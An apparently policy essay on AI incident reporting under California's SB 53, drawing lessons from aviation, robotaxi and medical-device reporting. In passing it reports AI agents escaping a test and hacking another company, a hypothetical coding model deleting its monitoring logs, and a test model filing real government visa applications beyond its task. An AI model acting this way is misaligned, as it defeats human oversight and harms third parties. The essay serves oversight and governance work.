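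The description is the most informative of the three items. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that for most of a year, Tesla was the only operator of self-driving cars to use the exception to withhold every description. Tesla argued that publication would harm it financially because competitors could use the information to assess its progress. Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published detailed accounts.

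Tesla released its descriptions in 2026, and many of them made the company look better. In six of the 17 crashes, another vehicle or rider had hit a stationary Tesla. But the descriptions also showed that a remote human operator had twice taken over a stuck car and driven it into an obstacle, first a metal fence and later a construction barricade. A crash count could not have revealed this problem, and a city would want to know about it when deciding whether to allow cars without a safety monitor on board.

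This case weakens the trade secrets argument, since Tesla's competitors had been publishing comparable accounts. The argument still has some force for AI, because an account of how a model evaded its monitors reveals more about the model's design than an account of a car hitting a fence reveals about the car's. But a regulator should ask a company to show what a rival could learn from each sentence it wants to remove.

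Naming companies can also mislead readers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. The company that monitors its cars best can therefore look the most dangerous. NHTSA also does not collect miles driven, so readers cannot calculate a crash rate. Some commenters on the order asked for more data of this kind in 2026. NHTSA refused in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), saying the order is an early warning system and not a way to score companies against each other.

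The 2025 amendments reduced what companies must report and extended the deadline for the most serious crashes from one day to five. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the old deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, although NHTSA's own follow-up often did not start for several days. Companies no longer have to report some minor collisions, and usually only one company has to report each crash. NHTSA expects the total work to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden.

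Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objected that the amendments did not meaningfully address underreporting. One of them may make underreporting harder to detect, because NHTSA no longer requires companies to submit a report for months in which they had no crashes. That change saved over a hundred companies a good deal of paperwork. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and having each sign a quarterly statement that no reportable incident had occurred would add very little paperwork. A developer that quietly decided not to report an incident would then have to sign a statement that could later prove false.

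That is roughly what happened to Cruise, a robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

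Cruise was not candid, even though it had to report and faced the prospect of publication. But the reporting requirement made the company put a specific account on record, and the car's cameras had recorded what that account omitted. An AI developer's transcripts could serve the same purpose as the car's video, but Cal OES cannot demand them.

### Medical devices: a public database with a hidden one beside it

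The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices in a database called MAUDE. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. Doctors and researchers search MAUDE when they suspect that a device is failing.

From the late 1990s, the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme let some manufacturers send periodic summaries instead of individual reports about problems the agency considered well understood. This spared the agency from reading thousands of near-identical reports, but the summaries did not appear in MAUDE, its public database. Few people outside the agency and the companies knew they existed.

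In March 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. For surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, MAUDE showed 84 reports of harm for 2016, while the hidden files contained nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents over two decades.

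The usual arguments for secrecy hardly applied here. Manufacturers had to report the malfunctions anyway, so hiding the summaries did little to encourage candour, and the same companies' other reports were already public. The secrecy resulted mostly from an effort to save time. It did more harm than a system known to be closed to the public would have, because a surgeon who searched MAUDE could reasonably think that 84 was close to the true figure.

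California's annual summary could mislead readers in the same way on a smaller scale, because it can omit unreviewed tips and developers' accounts of internal risk. Cal OES could avoid the FDA's mistake with little effort by listing the kinds of information it leaves out.

### What carries over to frontier AI

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven choices, and the table does the same for the aviation, car and medical device systems and for SB 53.

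| Design choice | Aviation (ASRS) | Automated vehicles (NHTSA) | Medical devices (FDA) | Frontier AI (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Mainly accountability | Both | Both |
| Who reports to whom | Individual workers to NASA | Manufacturers and operators to NHTSA | Mainly manufacturers to the FDA | Developers and the public to Cal OES |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety and security |
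| How far the danger has gone | Hazards and near misses | Crashes | Malfunctions, injuries and deaths | Mostly actual harm; also some deception |
| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory | Compulsory for manufacturers | Compulsory for developers; voluntary for the public |
| Who learns the reporter's identity | NASA, which then deletes it | Everyone | Everyone, for manufacturers | Cal OES and officials it shares reports with |
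| What follows | Alerts and public accounts | Public data, investigations and recalls | Public data, investigations and recalls | Review and an anonymized summary |

SB 53 requires companies to report incidents, as the car and device systems do, but it also protects the reporter's identity, as NASA does for pilots. NASA still publishes many of the pilots' accounts, while California withholds the developers' accounts too. Wei and Heim note that compulsory systems generally either name the reporting company or keep its identity confidential, so California's protection of developers is not unusual. The lack of published accounts is the larger departure from aviation practice.

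Wei and Heim doubt that ASRS would work as a model for AI, though many people have suggested it. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS for railways, with NASA again collecting the reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. A trusted agency and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough without the industry's support.

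Aviation and frontier AI differ mainly in who reports. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots alone. These pilots fly similar aircraft to the same airports under the same rules, so thousands of others can learn from one pilot's mistake, and removing the pilot's name is usually enough to hide who made it. Frontier AI has only a few rival companies, each with its own models and tests, so people can often guess which one an anonymous account describes.

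The reporters also have different things to lose. ASRS reports come from individuals, not businesses, and a pilot who files one gains personal protection. An AI developer reporting to Cal OES has to consider its shareholders, competitors and lawyers. Wei and Heim add that aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. They also say that close cooperation between regulators and AI companies might lead regulators to serve the companies' interests.

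AI companies have some reason to share information with one another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. However, it says how they use the agreement is unclear, and it found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information with industry partners. Even if the exchange works well, its warnings reach only a few companies, much as United's 1974 warning reached only its own pilots, and not the owner of a website that an agent might attack next.

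The closest equivalent to a pilot is probably an engineer inside an AI company. Engineers at several developers might see similar failures, and many would have personal reasons to want protection. An independent body could collect their accounts, remove their names and combine the accounts before publishing. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses in AI, so such a reporting system would fill a gap. It would have far fewer reporters than aviation, and a company might recognize its own incident and guess who had described it.

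The right amount of secrecy depends on how many reports publication would discourage. Suppose companies report 40 incidents to an agency that publishes nothing, and the agency finds the causes of a quarter of them, or 10. If publishing accounts of incidents let outside experts raise that share to half, the agency would learn more as long as companies still reported over 20 incidents. A voluntary system could easily lose half its reports, while a compulsory one should lose fewer. Even under a compulsory system, though, developers who decide what qualifies can still respond to publicity by reporting less.

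### Does reporting make lawsuits more likely?

Adam Thierer fears that incident reports would expose companies to lawsuits, while Caroline Jeanmarie thinks they would help companies defend themselves. Their dispute is partly about different stages of a lawsuit. A report can make a suit more likely because someone may learn from it that they have a claim. Once the suit has begun, the same report can help the company win if it shows that the company responded promptly and sensibly. A company deciding whether to report will tend to give more weight to the risk of being sued, since that risk is immediate and any benefit in court would come only after years of legal fees.

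California's lawsuit against OpenAI supports both positions. The state got its count of losses of control from OpenAI itself, and Thierer would expect a cautious lawyer to fear exactly that. But the state also complains that OpenAI had kept most of those cases from the public, so withholding them did not protect the company either.

Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer incident records if they expect those records to appear in court. A reporting law could therefore leave a developer with less evidence about its own failures. Manufacturers of other products have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public, so leaving disclosure to the courts would not guarantee that anyone else learned from a case.

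Jeanmarie's argument would be stronger if legislators settled the legal status of reports in advance. They could specify whether plaintiffs can obtain a report, whether filing one counts as admitting fault, and whether competition law allows developers to discuss incidents with each other. SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but this doesn't necessarily prevent plaintiffs from obtaining them in a lawsuit.

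### Releasing more without losing reports

California could release more than it does now in several ways. The earlier hypothetical case, in which a developer's coding model deletes the logs used to monitor it, helps show the drawbacks of each.

The simplest approach is to delay publication. Cal OES could hold the developer's account for a year, by which time the company would probably have replaced the model and its rivals would have little to gain from the details. But if a model can delete its own logs, other developers need to know within days. NASA handles this by sending alerts to those who can fix a hazard and publishing fuller accounts separately. A delay is also less useful when a flaw persists from one model to the next, so someone would have to check for that before publishing each account.

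Regulators could also publish incident reports with redactions and an explanation for each one. SB 53 already requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the safety documents they publish, and legislators could extend this rule to incident reports. NHTSA's experience suggests that the law should list the few items a company may withhold, and should not let a confidentiality claim succeed merely because nobody has ruled on it. NHTSA keeps properly claimed material secret until its chief counsel decides, which gives companies a reason to claim widely and wait. If a claim lapsed after 60 days unless Cal OES approved it, the developer would have to defend it promptly. Cal OES would need lawyers who understood AI well enough to judge these claims.

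Approved researchers could see more than the public. They could read the original report of the deleted logs under a confidentiality agreement, look for similar failures at other developers and publish their general findings. This would bring in expertise that Cal OES lacks while protecting most secrets. Deciding whom to approve would be difficult. The competitors' employees and online sceptics who asked useful questions about the Hugging Face breach might never pass vetting, and researchers who depended on continued access might soften their criticism. The rules would have to let researchers publish findings that embarrassed the developer or the agency.

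Legislators could also limit how the state uses a report against the company that filed it. A rule modelled on ASRS might waive or reduce the penalty if the developer deleted the logs unintentionally, nobody suffered harm and the developer reported the deletion within a short deadline. It would exclude deliberate concealment and repeat offenders. Prosecutors could still use logs and testimony obtained independently, though lawyers would argue about which evidence had come from the report. The protection would also be less useful than in aviation, since it would help mainly where a report revealed that the developer had broken its own safety framework.

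A cleaner solution would be to have one body learn from incidents and another punish violations. California weakens this separation by letting Cal OES pass reports on. NASA removes a pilot's name before it shares an account, so the FAA cannot easily use it to find someone to punish. Concealing a developer's identity would be harder, and a learning body without enforcement powers would depend on others to act. Its independence would do little good if they ignored its warnings, as the FAA did before the collision near Washington.

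### Reports that stay in one agency

Arnold and Llerena worry more about governments sharing too little with each other than about publishing too much. They compare incident reporting to an investment. Most of the work is done once a developer has investigated an incident and written a report, and an agency has received it. If the report then stays with a state agency that has little authority, society misses most of the benefit of that work.

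They want states to share reports with their governors and legislatures, and with the federal government when an incident affects national security. They also want the government to be able to warn companies that may have the same weakness. For example, if a report of deleted logs named a widely used monitoring tool, every developer using that tool would need to know.

Sharing with Europe could be especially useful, because European reports may contain far more detail. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice must report the chain of events, the model's involvement, the harm, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. They must also update an unresolved report every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the same incident were reportable in both places, the European Commission might know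 why it happened while Cal OES knew little more than the date and a brief description.

Confidentiality rules can obstruct sharing between government agencies, as they have in the car industry. NHTSA says federal law prevents it from giving state governments the redacted parts of crash reports, even though states have to deal with the cars on their roads. State transport departments therefore had no better access to Tesla's redacted descriptions than the public did. Legislators who want agencies to exchange confidential AI reports would need to authorize it explicitly, because an ordinary promise of confidentiality may exclude other officials as well as the public.

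Wider sharing carries risks too. Each additional office that receives a report could leak a trade secret or details of a vulnerability, and one of those offices may be able to prosecute the developer. Companies will write more guarded reports if they cannot tell who will read them. Sharing is also less useful if every agency asks for different information. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cyber incident reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates, which makes the data hard to combine.

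A sharing agreement could reduce these problems by naming the offices that may receive a report, stating what each may use it for and requiring all of them to protect it to the same standard. Agencies could also send each recipient only what it needs, leaving out details such as the names of the engineers who missed the alert. A federal cybersecurity team would need the technical details of how the model deleted its logs, while legislators deciding whether to change the definition of an incident would need to know what happened and why the current definition did or did not cover it.

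## How do incident reports lead to changes in the rules?

California has no process for turning incident reports directly into new rules. The one yearly review SB 53 creates, by the state's Department of Technology, covers which models and developers fall under the law, not which incidents they must report. In 2026, pressure to change the reporting threshold came from company disclosures, legislators and the Governor. By early December, this had led to detailed proposals and draft bills, but no new law on what developers must report.

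### The yearly review of who the law covers

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must assess recent evidence and recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It reports to the Legislature, which does not have to act on the advice. The California Legislature told the department to consider:

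- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, matching any federal legal definition that fits SB 53's purposes
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether developers can tell, before they train or release a model, that the law will apply to them
- how complicated it is to work out who is covered
- whether people other than the developer can verify the answer

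Counting computing operations is a simple test, and its result is predictable because developers plan their computing before training starts. A test of what a model can do would track the danger more closely, but nobody knows the result until the model exists. Outsiders would struggle to verify the count, since developers rarely publish it.

New definitions could improve reporting. If the Legislature lowered the computing threshold from 10^26 operations to the EU's 10^25, more developers would have to report. If it lowered the $500 million revenue threshold, more of them would face a penalty for not reporting. Neither change would have settled whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, because that dispute was about the kind of incident. The department could comment on the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk", but it isn't required to review them.

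An earlier draft of SB 53 would have allowed faster updates. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version that let the Attorney General change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. By September, according to the committee's later analysis, the bill only allowed the Department of Technology to offer guidance to the Legislature.

The California Department of Technology collected public comments through an online form open to anyone, but said it would review only those received before 1 June 2026. It asked people to leave out confidential information and warned that it might publish responses with their authors' names. The deadline passed more than five weeks before OpenAI launched the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, though the department can still consider later evidence itself. It does not appear to have published any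 recommendations yet.

The timing also delays any effect of the incident reports on the department's advice. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, when Cal OES must start producing annual summaries, so the report cannot draw on them. Suppose a developer voluntarily tells Cal OES in March 2027 about a serious incident involving a model just below the computing threshold. Cal OES could mention it in the summary due in January 2028, but the department's second report is due by the same date. The summary might not influence the department's advice until the report due by January 2029, and a bill passed that year would normally take effect in January 2030. Cal OES could save a year by sending the developer's report to the department, which SB 53 allows but does not require.

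Models below the threshold may matter more than legislators expected. In June, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang (2026) cite this demonstration in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* and argue that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

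### How the threshold came under review in 2026

The debate over the threshold began with company disclosures, because California had not yet produced an official summary. Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July breach, and Cal OES then told the August hearing that the breach had not met the threshold. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators.

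OpenAI also changed its position. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Legislature, it urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. After the breach, it called for California to strengthen the law it had opposed. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that supports tighter rules, Wiblin says the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for outside evaluators with very broad access inside every frontier company. A company that has already disclosed its failures may have less to lose from a law that makes its competitors do the same. But general support for a stronger law does not show which incidents a company would agree to report.

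On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order giving the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. He asked for advice on how to make loss-of-control incidents reportable, and on outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks, and a "kill switch" for emergencies. CalMatters noted that some of these ideas had been in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, the order also brought forward some deadlines by about a year in two laws on AI auditors that he had signed nine days earlier.

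In October, while the agencies worked, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the State Department processed none of the applications and that Anthropic itself told the government about them. Because the applications injured nobody, SB 53 would have required a report only if the model had deceived Anthropic in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk. Later that month, California legislators questioned AI executives and experts at another hearing, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

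### What the November report proposes

The Government Operations Agency's 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom announced it two days later. The agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Its main proposals on incident reporting, as CalMatters and Wiblin describe them, are:

- Developers would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone.
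- They would have 48 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident.
- Contractors and former employees would gain the whistleblower protections that California now gives to certain current employees.

Removing the injury requirement would almost certainly have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. Whether less dramatic cases were reportable would depend on how legislators defined "loss of control", a term SB 53 doesn't define. A narrow definition might cover only models that escape the systems in which their developer can stop them, while a broad one might cover any model that takes a significant action its developer has forbidden. The developer in the earlier hypothetical, whose coding model deletes its monitoring logs without leaving the company's network, would have to report the incident under the broad definition but perhaps not under the narrow one.

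California's 48-hour deadline would be shorter than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois, but it would not always produce an earlier report. The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California's deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident. In the example of the deleted logs, a New York company might have to report by 4 March, but a California company that confirmed the cause on 10 March could argue that its 48 hours ended on 12 March. Legislators could prevent this by adopting the reasonable-belief standard too.

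The whistleblower proposal would reverse part of a 2025 compromise. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who qualified for protection, including one that removed contractors. Protecting contractors matters more now because the November report also recommends that independent evaluators monitor developers continuously, and an evaluator who notices an unreported incident would usually not be the developer's employee. Former employees cannot be fired for speaking, but they may still fear a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement.

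Incident reporting is a small part of the report. The Governor of California emphasized the report's proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown orders, and limits on using AI to design more powerful AI.

### Reporting surprises and failed safeguards

Arnold and Llerena, the lawyers who analysed the Hugging Face breach, would go further than making every loss of control reportable. They want the duty to report to depend on whether information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but an event could also qualify because it was unexpected, because it revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or because a safeguard failed.

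The table applies SB 53, a rule covering any loss of control, and Arnold and Llerena's approach to five events.

| Event | SB 53 now | Any loss of control | Arnold and Llerena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test and hack another company, hurting nobody | Probably not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| A model submits a real government form instead of a practice copy | Probably not reportable | Depends on the definition | Reportable, as unexpected |
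| A coding model deletes its monitoring logs | Disputed | Depends on the definition | Reportable, as a failed safeguard |
| A thief copies a model's weights but has not used them | Not reportable | Probably not reportable, since a person took them | Reportable |
| A well-understood, harmless failure happens for the hundredth time | Probably not reportable | Could be reportable | Could be exempt |

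Loss of control is too narrow as the only new category because it would miss stolen weights. Someone could steal a dangerous model while it was doing exactly what its developer asked. A rule written to catch surprises can also be too broad, since a repeated failure may keep producing reports after everyone understands the cause.

To deal with both problems, Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have limited power to refine the reporting categories by regulation. The agency could add a new type of failure without waiting for a bill, and drop one that no longer produced much useful information. SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES make regulations for only one purpose, to designate federal standards that developers may follow instead. Legislators might reasonably worry that an agency would keep expanding its authority. They could limit the power to incidents related to catastrophic risk and require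 a public comment period before each change.

Regulations would also help with the "evidence dilemma" that Singer and colleagues describe in their guide to implementing SB 53. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. A reporting category that an agency can revise is less risky to adopt early than one fixed in a statute.

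Arnold and Llerena place less emphasis on speed than the November report does. They think deadlines could be looser for many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can concentrate on containing the problem. Where a quick report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice, followed by a fuller account once the event is over or when officials ask for one. This fits well with a 48-hour deadline if the law also requires the fuller account, but SB 53 does not.

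They also warn that a reporting duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that has to report only what its risk assessments find has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones if no rule sets a minimum standard for them. SB 53's summaries of internal risk have this weakness, because a large developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but largely decides how to assess it.

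### Objections to wider reporting

Wider reporting could produce more reports than officials can use, and the workload depends much more on how the law defines an incident than on the reporting form. Unnamed sources told the journalist Mills that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of AI incidents in 2026, many of them failed attempts. If a broad definition brought Cal OES 20,000 reports a year and each took half an hour to read, reading them would take 10,000 hours, the work of five to six full-time employees. If the law covered only models that got out of their developers' control, there would be far fewer reports. California alleges about 80 such cases at OpenAI, which one person could read in a week at the same speed.

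Reporting would also burden developers. NHTSA, the road safety agency, refused to require reports of near misses by automated vehicles, partly because of the extra work for manufacturers. Arnold and Llerena answer that the state can require reports of more kinds of event if it keeps most reports short and requires longer disclosures only for the most serious events. Their argument is persuasive for brief notices, but less so for the root-cause analysis that would make those notices useful.

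Another objection is that reporting rules favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more revenue. A compliance team costing $2 million a year would take 0.4% of a company's $500 million in revenue, but 20% of a start-up's $10 million. This is a minor concern while the law covers only frontier models, since few start-ups can afford to train one. It would become much more serious if California followed Matias and Zhang's advice and extended reporting to widely available models and agents. California might then need to give small developers a shorter form and more time, or require them to report only incidents that harmed someone.

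Many companies would prefer one federal system to separate state ones. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that top AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. The federal government has since begun to ask for incident reports. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

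These steps could affect California even though they did not create a federal reporting law. Cal OES can let developers follow a federal document instead of the state's rules only if that document sets a roughly equivalent standard. If California required developers to report any loss of control within 48 hours, the federal standard would have to be roughly equivalent to that too. Wider state reporting would therefore make it harder for a weak federal system to replace California's.

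Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to vote soon for a law overriding the states. He expects court challenges instead, based on free speech, California's power to regulate beyond its borders, and due process, with the due process claim aimed at the shutdown power. If legislators put everything in one bill, they could protect the reporting rules with a clause like SB 53's, which keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part.

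### A body built to make recommendations

The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is a useful comparison because it influences rules without being able to make them. It is independent of the agencies that regulate transport. Its investigators can demand records and question witnesses, and the board publishes its findings on probable cause. It then addresses recommendations to whoever could prevent a repeat, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or a state government. It cannot fine anyone or force them to adopt its recommendations.

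The NTSB follows up on its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to each one within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The NTSB rates replies as acceptable or unacceptable and records them in a public database, so anyone can see which recommendations an agency has rejected. The NTSB has long reported an acceptance rate of roughly 80%. This rate is not a measure of safety, because it counts small and large recommendations equally and a board could raise it by asking for less.

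The rate also does not show how widely response times vary. Within six weeks of the January 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, the board issued urgent recommendations to restrict helicopter flights there, and the Federal Aviation Administration acted within days. Automatic braking for trains took far longer. The board began recommending such systems after a 1969 crash in Connecticut, but despite public tracking of the delay, Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles killed 25 people. Railways finished installing them in 2020.

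California has no equivalent for AI. SB 53 does not empower Cal OES to investigate an incident or require it to publish the cause. The Department of Technology can recommend changes, but its assignment covers only three definitions, and nobody has to respond to its recommendations. The Attorney General can demand evidence, but the purpose is to build a case, not to explain a failure to other companies. Federal law generally keeps the NTSB's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, but SB 53 does not give incident reports that protection.

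The November report would move California slightly closer to the NTSB's approach. After each emergency shutdown order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. But incidents that end before officials can order a shutdown, such as the Hugging Face breach, would not trigger this duty. GovAI sees a similar gap in Europe, where OpenAI reported the breach but the rules do not require an independent investigation.

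Independence could be hard to preserve in AI, where few people have the necessary expertise and many of them work with the companies. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI developers so they can keep working with them. The November report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. A state-funded investigator would face less of this pressure but would still need the developer's logs and staff to understand what happened.

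### Bills and a lawsuit

Newsom wants to turn the recommendations into law before he leaves office in January. On 23 November he said his administration had drafted legislation that he hoped lawmakers would pass within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he announced plans for another executive order the following week, which would let agencies start preparing for the new laws before they passed. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports Newsom as saying that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name them, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

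The new Legislature takes office on 7 December, so most of the work will probably fall to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. In November, Becerra called the report a starting point and promised to work quickly with legislators on "full incident reporting", safety standards, independent verification and a shutdown power. Wiblin points out that he did not mention the proposed limits on using AI to develop AI. Wider reporting may therefore have a better chance of adoption than some of the report's more ambitious ideas, though Becerra has not said which incidents "full" reporting would include. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will not be in the Legislature to negotiate the changes because he won a seat in Congress, where he has promised to introduce AI safety legislation.

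Even a bill that passed quickly might not take effect for some time. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Legislators could pass it as an urgency measure, which takes effect immediately, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but a bill might have to be weakened to win nearly all their votes. The Governor could also call a special session. Jefferson Public Radio reports that a law passed in a special session could take effect immediately, but under California's constitution it would take effect about three months after the session ends unless it was an urgency measure.

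Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, relying on public nuisance and unfair competition laws rather than SB 53's reporting duty. The state is asking for civil penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's conduct. If it wins, a judge could impose requirements that are not yet in law, but they would apply only to OpenAI. The case could also produce sworn testimony about how OpenAI detected and classified its incidents, which would help legislators decide what developers should have to report. A settlement could keep much of that evidence from becoming public.
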